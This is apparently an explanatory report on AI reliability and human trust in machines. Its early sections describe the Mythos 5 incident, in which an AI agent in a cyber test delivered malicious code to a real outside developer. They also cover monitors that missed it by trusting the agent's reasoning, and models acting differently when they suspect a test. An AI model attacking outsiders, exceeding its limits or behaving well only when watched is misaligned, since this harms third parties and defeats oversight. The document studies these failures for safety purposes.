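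The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that the agent had concluded in its reasoning that the website hosting the project was probably real, but apparently still took the project's developers for part of the scenario. The testers were mistaken too. They had set tasks with no apparent solution and had not thought it necessary to forbid deceiving outsiders. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it had not been clear that such instructions were needed for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as intended and respect its limits. AISI's security team noticed a problem on 28 July, when it detected unusual data transfers leaving the research systems.

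*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested whether better information would have prevented the attack. A model on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from it. The AISI team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They either let the model resume, with another program simulating the outside world, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

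With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even with all sixteen, it attacked in every run the team observed. The table shows these results alongside Anthropic's experiments on its own Mythos 5 incident.

| Experiment | Information given to Mythos 5 | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signs that the systems were real | Acknowledged more often that they might be real, but took harmful steps about as often as before |
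| Anthropic | A plain statement, just before the decision, that the system was live on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Anthropic | A reminder of the exercise's limits, just before the decision | Stopped 90% of the time |
| Anthropic | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |
| AISI | Sixteen additions to the summary | Attacked in every observed run |
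| AISI | The same additions and a section telling it not to attack | Attacked in 3 of 25 runs |

A plain statement that the system was real stopped the model in Anthropic's experiment, but sixteen additions did not stop it in AISI's. Timing could explain some of the difference. Anthropic's statement was in the latest message before the decision, while AISI's additions were part of a long summary of earlier work. The reminder also lost much of its effect within three turns. But the teams studied different incidents with different methods, and neither tested this explanation on both incidents.

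In either case, Mythos 5 differs from a Patriot crew, which would not have fired if it had known the object on its screen was a Tornado. Mythos 5 could receive the equivalent information, give the right answer when asked, and still continue with what it was doing. An overseer who interviewed the model to check that it understood the situation would have heard accurate answers and trusted it more than its conduct deserved.

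Mythos 5 was the worst case, but other models showed a similar gap. In AISI's replays, all of the seven models tested except Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect Mythos 5 of motivated reasoning. It took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. It made more errors of this type than less capable Claude models, and every such error the team found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary incompetence would probably produce some errors in the other direction. The team could not establish the cause because it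 knows little about how the developers trained these models.

The same reasoning can mislead whoever checks the model's work. Anthropic tested automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the setting as simulated. Its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that relies on the agent's description of the situation can repeat the agent's mistake, like the officer in Nairobi who shared the medical aid's wrong standard for blood oxygen. It needs some independent evidence, such as a record of which outside systems the agent has contacted.

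### Evaluation awareness

In these incidents, models treated the real world as a test. When a model correctly recognizes a test, that also creates a problem for anyone who relies on the results. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or belief that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that use this awareness to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, or to appear safer and more cooperative than they are.

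The effect on test data resembles a distribution shift, except that the difference lies partly in how the model interprets the cases. The measured rate of bad behaviour is an average that depends on the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, just as the ambulance machine's accuracy depended on its mix of cases.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects it is being tested and misbehaves 20% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 0.04 × 20% = 0.8%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its real work, the rate there will be 0.90 × 20% = 18%. Running more of the same tests would only measure the 0.8% more precisely. But if the model misbehaves 5% of the time whether or not it suspects a test, testers will measure 5%, the same rate as in its real work.

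A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. The LessWrong essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whether or not the model thinks someone is testing it. An invariant model could recognise every test without making the results less useful.

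The 96% in the example is a real measurement from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. By itself, this does not show that the suspicion changed the model's behavior. A model can raise a possibility and then dismiss it, or decide to act as though the consequences were real. The figure also does not measure what the model would have done without the suspicion, which testers need for comparison.

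Splitting the test runs by whether the model mentioned a test would not provide that comparison. At a mention rate of 96%, only forty of a thousand runs would have no mention. Those forty might involve unusually realistic scenarios, or tasks that offered less temptation, so a difference in behaviour could come from the tasks. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

A better method is to change the model's awareness of being evaluated while keeping the task fixed. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at the testing organisation Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed this awareness and fell when they added it. This is much stronger evidence that awareness can affect behaviour, though it concerns earlier models and does not show how large the effect is in Mythos 5.2.

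Anthropic has some evidence about Mythos 5.2 from an audit that cheema cites. Investigators looked for signs of test awareness inside the model, and an AI judge scored how far those signs were connected to what it did. The judge found a link to a concrete choice or action in 43% of the model's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. That suggests awareness shaped some decisions, but cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore do not know how much to adjust Anthropic's safety results for evaluation awareness.

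The same uncertainty applies to the apparent progress since Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated security exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic may have improved its training, but the newer Claude models also raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The team could not tell how much of the drop came from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests.

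Two models can score zero for different reasons. Neither Opus 5.5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ever attempted delivery. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, while the main reason in GPT-5.5's chain of thought was that practical obstacles stood in the way. Someone who saw only the scores might trust the models equally, although GPT-5.5 might well attack if the obstacles disappeared.

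Results can also look too bad when a model suspects a test, because it may do things it would not do if it thought its surroundings were real. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It might have been more careful on a real network. AISI still recommends treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, because Mythos 5 used the same justification when its targets were real. That seems sensible, since a model that behaves well only when it believes its surroundings are real may behave badly when it mistakes a real setting for a simulation.

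### How far Anthropic's evidence can rule out misalignment

Developers must use this mixed evidence to decide whether to release or rely on a model. Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

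METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

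Those conclusions are compatible. A person can reasonably think a bridge will hold today's light traffic without trusting the inspection that passed it. But confidence based on what a model cannot do should weaken as models become more capable, unless the evidence about how they behave improves as quickly. Anthropic's experience gives some reason to doubt that it will. The company acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as the Mythos 5 incident did, and that it had never tested an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution.

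For METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The internal version included examples that the public one left out, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who had read only the public report would have had reason to trust that monitoring more than METR did.

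## How people form expectations of a machine

Most people who use an AI system have not read its test reports. They see it handle a few cases, perhaps hear an accuracy figure, and use that to decide which other tasks to give it. Their expectations affect how well the system performs because they determine which questions people ask it. For example, a model's weakness in tax law does no damage if nobody asks it about tax.

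### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, build this into the definition of performance. A benchmark scores a model f on a fixed mix of questions. If p(x) is the share of question x in that mix, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 when the model answers x correctly and 0 when it doesn't, then

benchmark performance = Σ p(x) × t(x, f(x))

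In ordinary use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they believe about the model. Vafa and colleagues write this distribution as h(x | f), so that

performance in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

A better model gets more answers right, but it may also lead people to ask it different questions, a distribution shift that the users themselves cause.

One example compares two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. The second model can answer everything the first can and more, so it can't score lower on any fixed set of questions. But a user who tries both might correctly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic and wrongly conclude that the second can do all three. If she has 100 questions of each kind, she gives the first model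 only the arithmetic questions, and it gets all 100 right. She gives the second model all 300, and it gets 200 right, so its accuracy on the questions she gives it is 67%.

The second model has given her 100 extra right answers along with 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, she would have been better off with the weaker model.

Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for how people predict a model's performance on some questions from its answers to others. To measure it, they asked people online how likely an unnamed language model was to get a question right, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't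 revise their estimate, so the researchers looked for pairs that would make people revise it. They also trained a small language model to predict the revisions. It predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

The team then compared the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight language models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. When wrong answers were penalized so heavily that a user would want 99% confidence before relying on the model, GPT-4 matched worst, at 0.379, and the small model Alpaca matched best, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes do serious harm, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose for them.

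The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The gap between the best and worst models is only about one point. At that weighting, the score also depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model's wrong answers, regardless of how many there are. For both GPT-4 and Alpaca, the predicted belief that a wrong answer would be right averaged a little over 60%. A GPT-4 user could therefore be just as bad at anticipating errors as an Alpaca user and still encounter fewer of them. The test gives better evidence that greater capability did not make a model's errors easier to anticipate.

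All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones. But the errors that mislead people persist. Llama-2, one of the eight, correctly tracked footballers as they swapped positions but then failed on an almost identical problem. Leading models showed the same pattern in the 2026 exam by Kelly and colleagues.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that, across tasks involving grammar, travel and questions about images, people's belief in the AI's accuracy most strongly predicted whether they delegated a decision to it. The link was weakest for images, where people delegated most decisions anyway. Beliefs also carried over unevenly from one task to another. People using an assistant that offers many functions in one window could therefore over-rely on some and neglect others.

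A worker with a perfectly accurate view of a machine may still delegate too much to it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI whose reliability varies sharply between tasks, points out that a worker who delegates saves effort while the organisation bears the consequences of errors.

### Judging a machine as if it were a person

People generalise about a machine's abilities in ways that make more sense for another person. Someone who fails at simple addition is probably bad at algebra too, and someone who solves a hard problem can probably solve an easy one. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call the habit of applying this reasoning to AI "human projection".

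In one study, ChatGPT 3.5 correctly answered 82% of 414 maths problems from an international school test, compared with 67% for people, but it did no better on problems that people found easy than on those they found hard. Participants asked to predict its results still expected it to struggle with the harder problems, though only about half as strongly as they did for a human. Their estimates of its performance fell most after it failed an easy problem and rose most after it solved a hard one.

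Projection can lead people to use a machine for everything or for nothing. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to a human or to the AI and saw each result. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans were right 78% of the time on the easy ones and 23% on the hard ones. Participants then chose who would do ten more problems of each type. The best choice was humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which would give about 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for both.

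When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants used it for both types. When the researchers presented it as a featureless black box, only 15% did, and the share making the best choice rose from 55% to 73%. Each version had fewer than 60 participants, and Dreyfuss and Raux had picked success rates that made over-use likely, so the 34% doesn't show how common the mistake is elsewhere. Using the AI for both types also lost participants only about one right answer in 20, so they had little reason to look for something better.

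*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

Projection can also make people give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The mistaken answers were equally useless, but some were stranger than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless but understandable, while a recommendation for baby food is bizarre. Among parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones. Yet parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful.

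How hard people find a problem was useless for predicting how ChatGPT 3.5 would do on these problems, and it would also have misled users about the picture questions in Kelly and colleagues' exam. It is still a sensible first guess for someone who knows nothing else about a machine.

### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how a model's stated accuracy affects people's trust in it before and after they see it at work. Their 1,994 online participants read about real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some participants learned that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of its test cases, while others got no figure.

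Over the first 20 dates, people who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its prediction more often than those who had been told 60%, 70% or nothing. Everyone then learned that the model had been right on 80% of those dates. Over the next 20 dates, the stated accuracy still affected how often people switched, but much less. It explained about 6% of the variation between participants before the feedback and 1.4% afterwards.

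Two more experiments varied the observed accuracy. When the model got only 55% of the first 20 dates right, people told it was 90% accurate no longer followed it detectably more than people told it was 60% accurate. When the claims were further apart, at 90% and 50%, the higher claim still had an effect after people saw the same 55% accuracy. Observed accuracy affected trust whichever figure people had been told.

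How much weight the 20 dates deserve depends on why the two figures differ. The stated accuracies came from 500 test cases. If the new dates are like those cases, someone who has heard 95% should barely change her mind, because 16 right answers out of 20 lower the combined figure only to (475 + 16) / 520, or about 94%. If the new dates are different, the test cases may be of little use to her, and she has only the 20 dates to go on, which give 80% with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. She can't tell from the percentages alone which situation she is in.

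After the feedback, participants agreed with the model more often whatever accuracy they had been told, even if they had been told 95% and then saw 80%. Yin and colleagues think people were simply comparing the model with themselves, since only 3.4% of participants had done as well as it had. That comparison makes sense for someone deciding whose prediction to use. But when the model's stated accuracy was 90% and its observed accuracy was 55%, even people who had done worse than the model did not clearly trust it more.

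Participants had little at stake. Half earned ten cents for each correct prediction, which made no detectable difference to their trust, but a doctor deciding on a treatment might behave differently.

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally had a larger effect than its confidence scores on whether people followed it. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used familiar analogies to make a system's accuracy easier to understand, but found that better understanding did not necessarily lead to better reliance.

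### Agreement with one's own judgement

People often can't find out how accurate a machine has been. A university may wait years to learn whether it admitted the right students, and it never learns how the rejected ones would have done. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people without this feedback judge a model partly by how often it agrees with them.

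Lu and Yin also asked people to make predictions about speed dates with help from a model. The first 20 were dates on which people in a pilot study had felt confident and had mostly given the same answer. The model gave that popular answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them for different groups. Everyone then saw the same ten further dates with the same model predictions. The more the model had agreed with people on the first 20, the more they relied on it for the last ten. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin revealed the model's accuracy after the first 20 dates, and people then decided how much to rely on the model mostly from its accuracy rather than from how often it had agreed with them.

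A person's agreement with a machine is useful evidence of the machine's accuracy if the person is usually right and the machine makes unrelated mistakes. Suppose she answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. She and the machine agree when both are right or both are wrong, so a machine that is right 90% of the time will agree with her on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the questions. A machine that is right 60% of the time will agree with her on only 56%. The more accurate machine agrees with her more often, so she would be right to prefer it.

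A person who judges machines by how often they agree with her will overrate one that shares her mistakes. If she is right on 80% of the questions, a perfect machine will agree with her only 80% of the time, while one that makes all the same judgements as her will agree every time and be wrong on 20% of the questions. She will choose the second machine, which can't correct her. Counting only the cases on which she feels confident may not help, because the first 20 dates in Lu and Yin's study included some on which most people were confidently wrong.

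### Learning where a machine errs

With enough feedback, people can learn which cases a machine gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used an online game to study how people learn a machine's "error boundary", which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Objects moved along a virtual assembly line, and a machine named Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Players could accept the recommendation or press a button that gave them the right answer.

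Players earned four cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost sixteen for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting makes money on average only when 4p > 16(1 − p), or p > 80%. Players could not judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

For one player, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. She learned about the blue ones separately, made another mistake on a red one, and only after about 45 rounds treated all small circles as unreliable. Her first rule was too narrow, so she over-relied on Marvin for the blue circles. A player who distrusted Marvin on every small shape would instead reject good advice about small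 squares.

Players did better when Marvin's errors followed a simple pattern, such as mistakes on red squares, than when they followed two patterns at once. They also did worse as the number of visible features increased. Random errors were harder still, and the share of players who chose correctly stayed near 50% when Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the others. The payoffs may have contributed, because accepting advice on the other objects earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent instead of 4.

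These results probably overstate how well people learn at work. Players found out after every round whether they had chosen well, and Bansal and colleagues left out the lowest-scoring quarter. A machine may also use information that its user can't see. Two patients who look the same to a doctor may differ in the data the machine uses, so errors with a clear cause can seem random to the doctor.

Two systems with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers should sometimes accept a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier for users to learn. That makes sense where a person checks each output, but it would reduce accuracy with no benefit if nobody would override the machine.

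### Why a more accurate update can make a team worse

When developers replace a model, the new one may make errors in different cases from those its users have learned to expect. Bansal and colleagues describe their earlier study, in which updating to a more accurate model lowered the performance of people working with it. The payoffs in the Marvin game show how this can happen.

Suppose small circles make up 20% of objects, and the old Marvin is wrong about all of them but right about everything else. An experienced player overrides it on small circles and accepts its other answers. The new Marvin is right about small circles but wrong about large red squares, which make up 10% of objects. Its accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, but the player doesn't know what has changed.

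| Earnings per 100 objects | Old Marvin (80% accurate) | New Marvin (90% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Player accepts everything | 0 cents | 200 cents |
| Player overrides only on small circles | 320 cents | 120 cents |
| Player knows the current errors | 320 cents | 360 cents |

After the update, the experienced player's earnings fall from 320 cents to 120. She gets nothing for the small circles, which she still overrides although Marvin now handles them correctly, and she loses 160 cents on the red squares. A player who knew nothing about Marvin and accepted everything would earn more than before.

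The experienced player will eventually earn more than before if she learns the new version's errors. But if that takes her 100 objects at the lower rate, she will have earned 200 cents less than she would have with the old version. She will then gain 40 cents per 100 objects, so she will need another 500 objects to make up the loss. If updates are frequent, she might never have enough time to do so.

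Developers can measure the problem by calculating compatibility, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. In this example, the old Marvin handled 80 of every 100 objects correctly and the new one is right on 70 of those 80, so the compatibility is 87.5%. Developers can also train the new model with an extra penalty for errors on cases its predecessor got right. This can reduce improvement elsewhere, so it is most worthwhile when users have had time to learn the old errors and new ones would have serious consequences.

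### How trust changes over time

A common account of trust in machines is that people start with too much of it. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, write that people generally assume at first that automation is perfect, and that any mistake then quickly erodes their trust. They give the example of a system that takes control of an F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground. In one study, a pilot said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The researchers did not observe this, but the prediction matters because the system has been credited with saving 13 pilots.

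The speed-dating experiments don't fit the first part of this account very well. Participants who received no accuracy figure followed the model about as often as those told it was 60% or 70% accurate, so they were far from assuming it was perfect. People may expect more of a flight computer than of a program that predicts romance.

Further evidence suggests that errors affect trust more than successes do. Yin and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst and others in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it predicted better than humans did, a pattern researchers call algorithm aversion. But participants in Yin's own study trusted the model more after learning that it had been wrong on a fifth of the dates, perhaps because they saw only the total and not the individual mistakes.

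A simple formula can describe a drop in trust and the recovery after it. Let trust be the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to the machine being right next time. After each case,

new trust = old trust + w × (outcome − old trust)

where the outcome is 1 if the machine was right and 0 if it was wrong, and w is the weight the person gives to the latest case. The table follows someone who starts at 0.95, sees one error, and then sees only correct outputs. In the middle column, w is always 0.1. In the right-hand column, it is 0.1 after a correct output and 0.3 after an error. Both weights are illustrative.

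| | Errors and successes weigh the same | Errors weigh three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| After one error | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| After 5 correct outputs | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| After 10 correct outputs | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| After 18 correct outputs | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With the heavier weight on errors, trust takes 18 correct outputs to recover instead of 10. If the machine is right 90% of the time and its errors fall at random, trust averages 0.90 in the long run with equal weights, but 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.75 with the heavier weight on errors, so the person permanently underrates the machine. This caution can be reasonable when errors do serious harm, though it would be better to estimate the machine's accuracy correctly and then require it to be high.

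Some evidence fits the formula. Yin and colleagues cite work by Yu and others on a simulated factory line, where users' trust settled at a level that corresponded to the system's accuracy, although failures affected trust more than successes did. In those conditions, people kept using the system and kept learning how well it had performed.

Real behaviour departs from the formula. The formula gives every error the same effect, but strange errors and failures on easy tasks damage trust more than other errors do. It also uses one number for trust in the whole machine, whereas Marvin's players learned to distrust its advice on small circles while accepting it on other shapes. And it predicts that people who expected 95% accuracy and saw 80% would trust the model less, yet Yin's participants followed the model more, apparently because they had done worse themselves.

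The formula also assumes that people see an outcome every time. A pilot who switches off a system will not see it work correctly, so his trust cannot recover. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes the same problem when a machine improves. People who delegate cautiously don't try the new version on tasks the old one failed, so they may never discover that it can now do them.

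## Whether people notice when a machine becomes unreliable

A machine can also get worse while people go on using it. For example, its advice can become unreliable after a hospital buys new scanners, or after a developer replaces the model but keeps its name. Users who notice can stop following the advice or check it more closely. Experiments on whether people notice have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers have measured different things.

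### Trust ratings and agreement rates

Asking people how much they trust a machine isn't enough to show whether their trust is calibrated, because calibration also depends on how reliable the machine is. A rating of four out of five is too high for a machine that is right half the time and may be too low for one that is nearly always right.

Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated doesn't establish whether it is. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea about a system each had chosen. They rated how closely their trust matched the system's performance and how well they could judge when to trust it. People who trusted their system more also rated their calibration higher, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.63. That result could come from people whose trust was well founded or from people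 who trusted too much and felt sure they were right to. Rehman had no data on how the systems performed, and cautions that perceived calibration may differ from actual calibration.

Counting how often people follow the machine avoids self-report but has a different weakness. Suppose three radiologists each mark 100 scans as normal or abnormal, then see a machine's answers and may change their own. Each radiologist is initially right on 60 scans, and the machine is right on 80. Both are right on 50 scans and both are wrong on 10. Only the machine is right on 30, and only the radiologist is right on the last 10. No radiologist changes an answer that matches the machine's.

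| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B | Radiologist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the machine's | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| Switched when wrong and the machine was right | 21 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Held firm when right and the machine was wrong | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Correct final answers | 75 | 87 | 67 |

All three agree with the machine 87% of the time, but C makes 33 errors and B makes only 13.

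### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 that researchers should look only at the cases in the table's two middle rows, where the person and the machine start out with different answers and one of them is right. Raees and Papangelis describe the two resulting measures:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

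relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Radiologist A scores 21/30 = 0.7 on the first ratio and 4/10 = 0.4 on the second. The two scores need to be read together, because someone who switched on 70% of disagreements at random would score 0.7 and 0.3. However often someone switches at random, the two ratios add up to about 1. A's add up to 1.1, so she is barely better than chance at telling good advice from bad. B's add up to 1.9. C's add up to less than 0.6, which means that C was more likely to switch when the machine was wrong than when it was right.

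The ratios leave out the ten scans on which the radiologist and the machine made the same mistake. An older measure counts those as over-reliance because the final answer matches the wrong advice, even though the advice did not change the radiologist's answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the older approach and ten used the newer one, so two papers that report "over-reliance" may be counting different errors.

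The newer approach also requires people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. Many people at work look at the machine's output first, so they leave no record of what they would have thought without it. Even with such a record, there may be few relevant cases, and a score of 4 out of 10 has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way.

### Relying too much and relying in the wrong cases

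Neither ratio shows what would help a person do better. To address this, Guo and colleagues published a measure in 2024 based on statistical decision theory. It compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and splits the shortfall into two parts. One comes from following the machine too often or too rarely, and the other from failing to distinguish cases where the person should follow it from cases where they shouldn't.

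Suppose a radiologist and a machine disagree on 100 scans, 50 of them sharp and 50 blurred. The machine is right on 45 of the sharp scans and 15 of the blurred ones. An ideal radiologist would follow the machine on all the sharp scans and none of the blurred ones, and would be right on 45 + 35 = 80 scans.

This radiologist follows the machine on 70 scans. If she chose the best 70, all the sharp scans and 20 of the blurred ones, she would be right on 45 + 6 + 21 = 72. She therefore loses 8 correct answers by following the machine too often. She actually follows it on 35 sharp scans and 35 blurred ones, and is right on only 54. She loses these other 18 correct answers because she doesn't separate sharp scans from blurred ones.

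A manager who saw only that she relied on the machine too much might tell her to trust it less. If she followed the machine on only 50 scans, still split evenly, her score would fall from 54 to 50, because the machine is right in 60 of the 100 disagreements. Trusting it less will help only after she learns which scans it misreads.

Benk and Sokol extend their objection about unsettled decisions to this measure, because it assumes known payoffs, perfectly rational updating and an optimal benchmark.

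One criticism of research in this field is that it defines trust calibration and appropriate reliance as different things but measures them in largely the same way, often by counting how often people follow the machine's predictions. A typical study varies how trustworthy the machine is and records how much people rely on it. But a fall in reliance doesn't necessarily mean a fall in trust, since people can trust a machine without relying on it.

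### A heart-sound aid that failed in stages

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) measured trust, confidence and accuracy separately while a machine got worse. The 48 German-speaking participants were 11 experienced doctors, 19 residents (who practise under supervision) and 18 final-year medical students, though the researchers call them all physicians.

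Participants listened through headphones to 40 recorded heart sounds, saw two visual displays of each, and classified it as normal or abnormal. An AI aid recommended an answer. According to the instructions, the aid had been 96% accurate in validation, correctly identifying 97% of abnormal sounds (its sensitivity) and 89% of normal sounds (its specificity).

The researchers had edited the aid's recommendations by hand. The aid was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Its early errors were mostly false alarms, as its stated figures would suggest, but in the last ten it also missed all five abnormal hearts. For those ten, the researchers added another sign that something was wrong by pairing each sound with the image of a different recording.

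Half the participants saw the aid's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half first had to give their own classification and their confidence in it, and could then revise both. Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before a machine can influence them. The researchers expected it to help people catch the aid's errors. Both groups rated their trust after every fifth recording. The researchers never told them whether an answer was right.

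| Average across both groups | First ten recordings | Last ten recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's accuracy | 90% | 0% |
| Participants' accuracy after seeing the advice | 81.5% | 58.3% |
| Confidence in own classification (1 to 5) | 3.39 | 3.04 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.03 |

Participants resisted some of the bad advice, and from the second block on they were more accurate than the aid. But they were less accurate than the forcing group's unaided judgements, which did not get significantly worse during the experiment. The advice therefore led people away from correct answers they could have reached alone. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, participants' final answers still matched the aid's about 42% of the time.

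Trust fell by 0.37 points on a five-point scale where 3 meant "neutral". On average, participants were still neutral about an aid that had just been wrong ten times in a row. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had very poor resolution, because it hardly changed when the aid's capability fell sharply.

In the forcing group, people's confidence in their first, unaided answers fell before their trust in the aid did. Confidence was significantly lower by the third block, while trust was not significantly lower until the fourth. People had become less confident in their own answers even though the accuracy of those answers had not dropped.

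After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the aid had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. These counts come from open-ended answers, and the two researchers who coded them agreed only moderately at first.

### Why a first opinion did not help

Cognitive forcing did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, people who had recorded their own answer before seeing the advice were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% of those who had seen the advice first. The effect of the aid's decline differed significantly between the groups, in the opposite direction to the researchers' prediction. But each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely, so the 12.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points. This is good evidence against a large benefit from forcing in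 this task, but weak evidence that forcing did harm.

One reason may be that a first opinion reveals a disagreement without revealing who is wrong. Take a physician who is right on 80% of recordings and believes the stated accuracy of 96%. If her errors and the aid's are unrelated, they will disagree in two situations:

she is wrong and the aid is right: 0.20 × 0.96 = 19.2% of recordings

she is right and the aid is wrong: 0.80 × 0.04 = 3.2% of recordings

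On those figures, the aid is right in 19.2 / 22.4, or 86%, of their disagreements, so it makes sense for her to defer to it each time, no matter how carefully she listened first. She goes wrong because the 96% figure no longer holds, and she can't learn that from any single recording.

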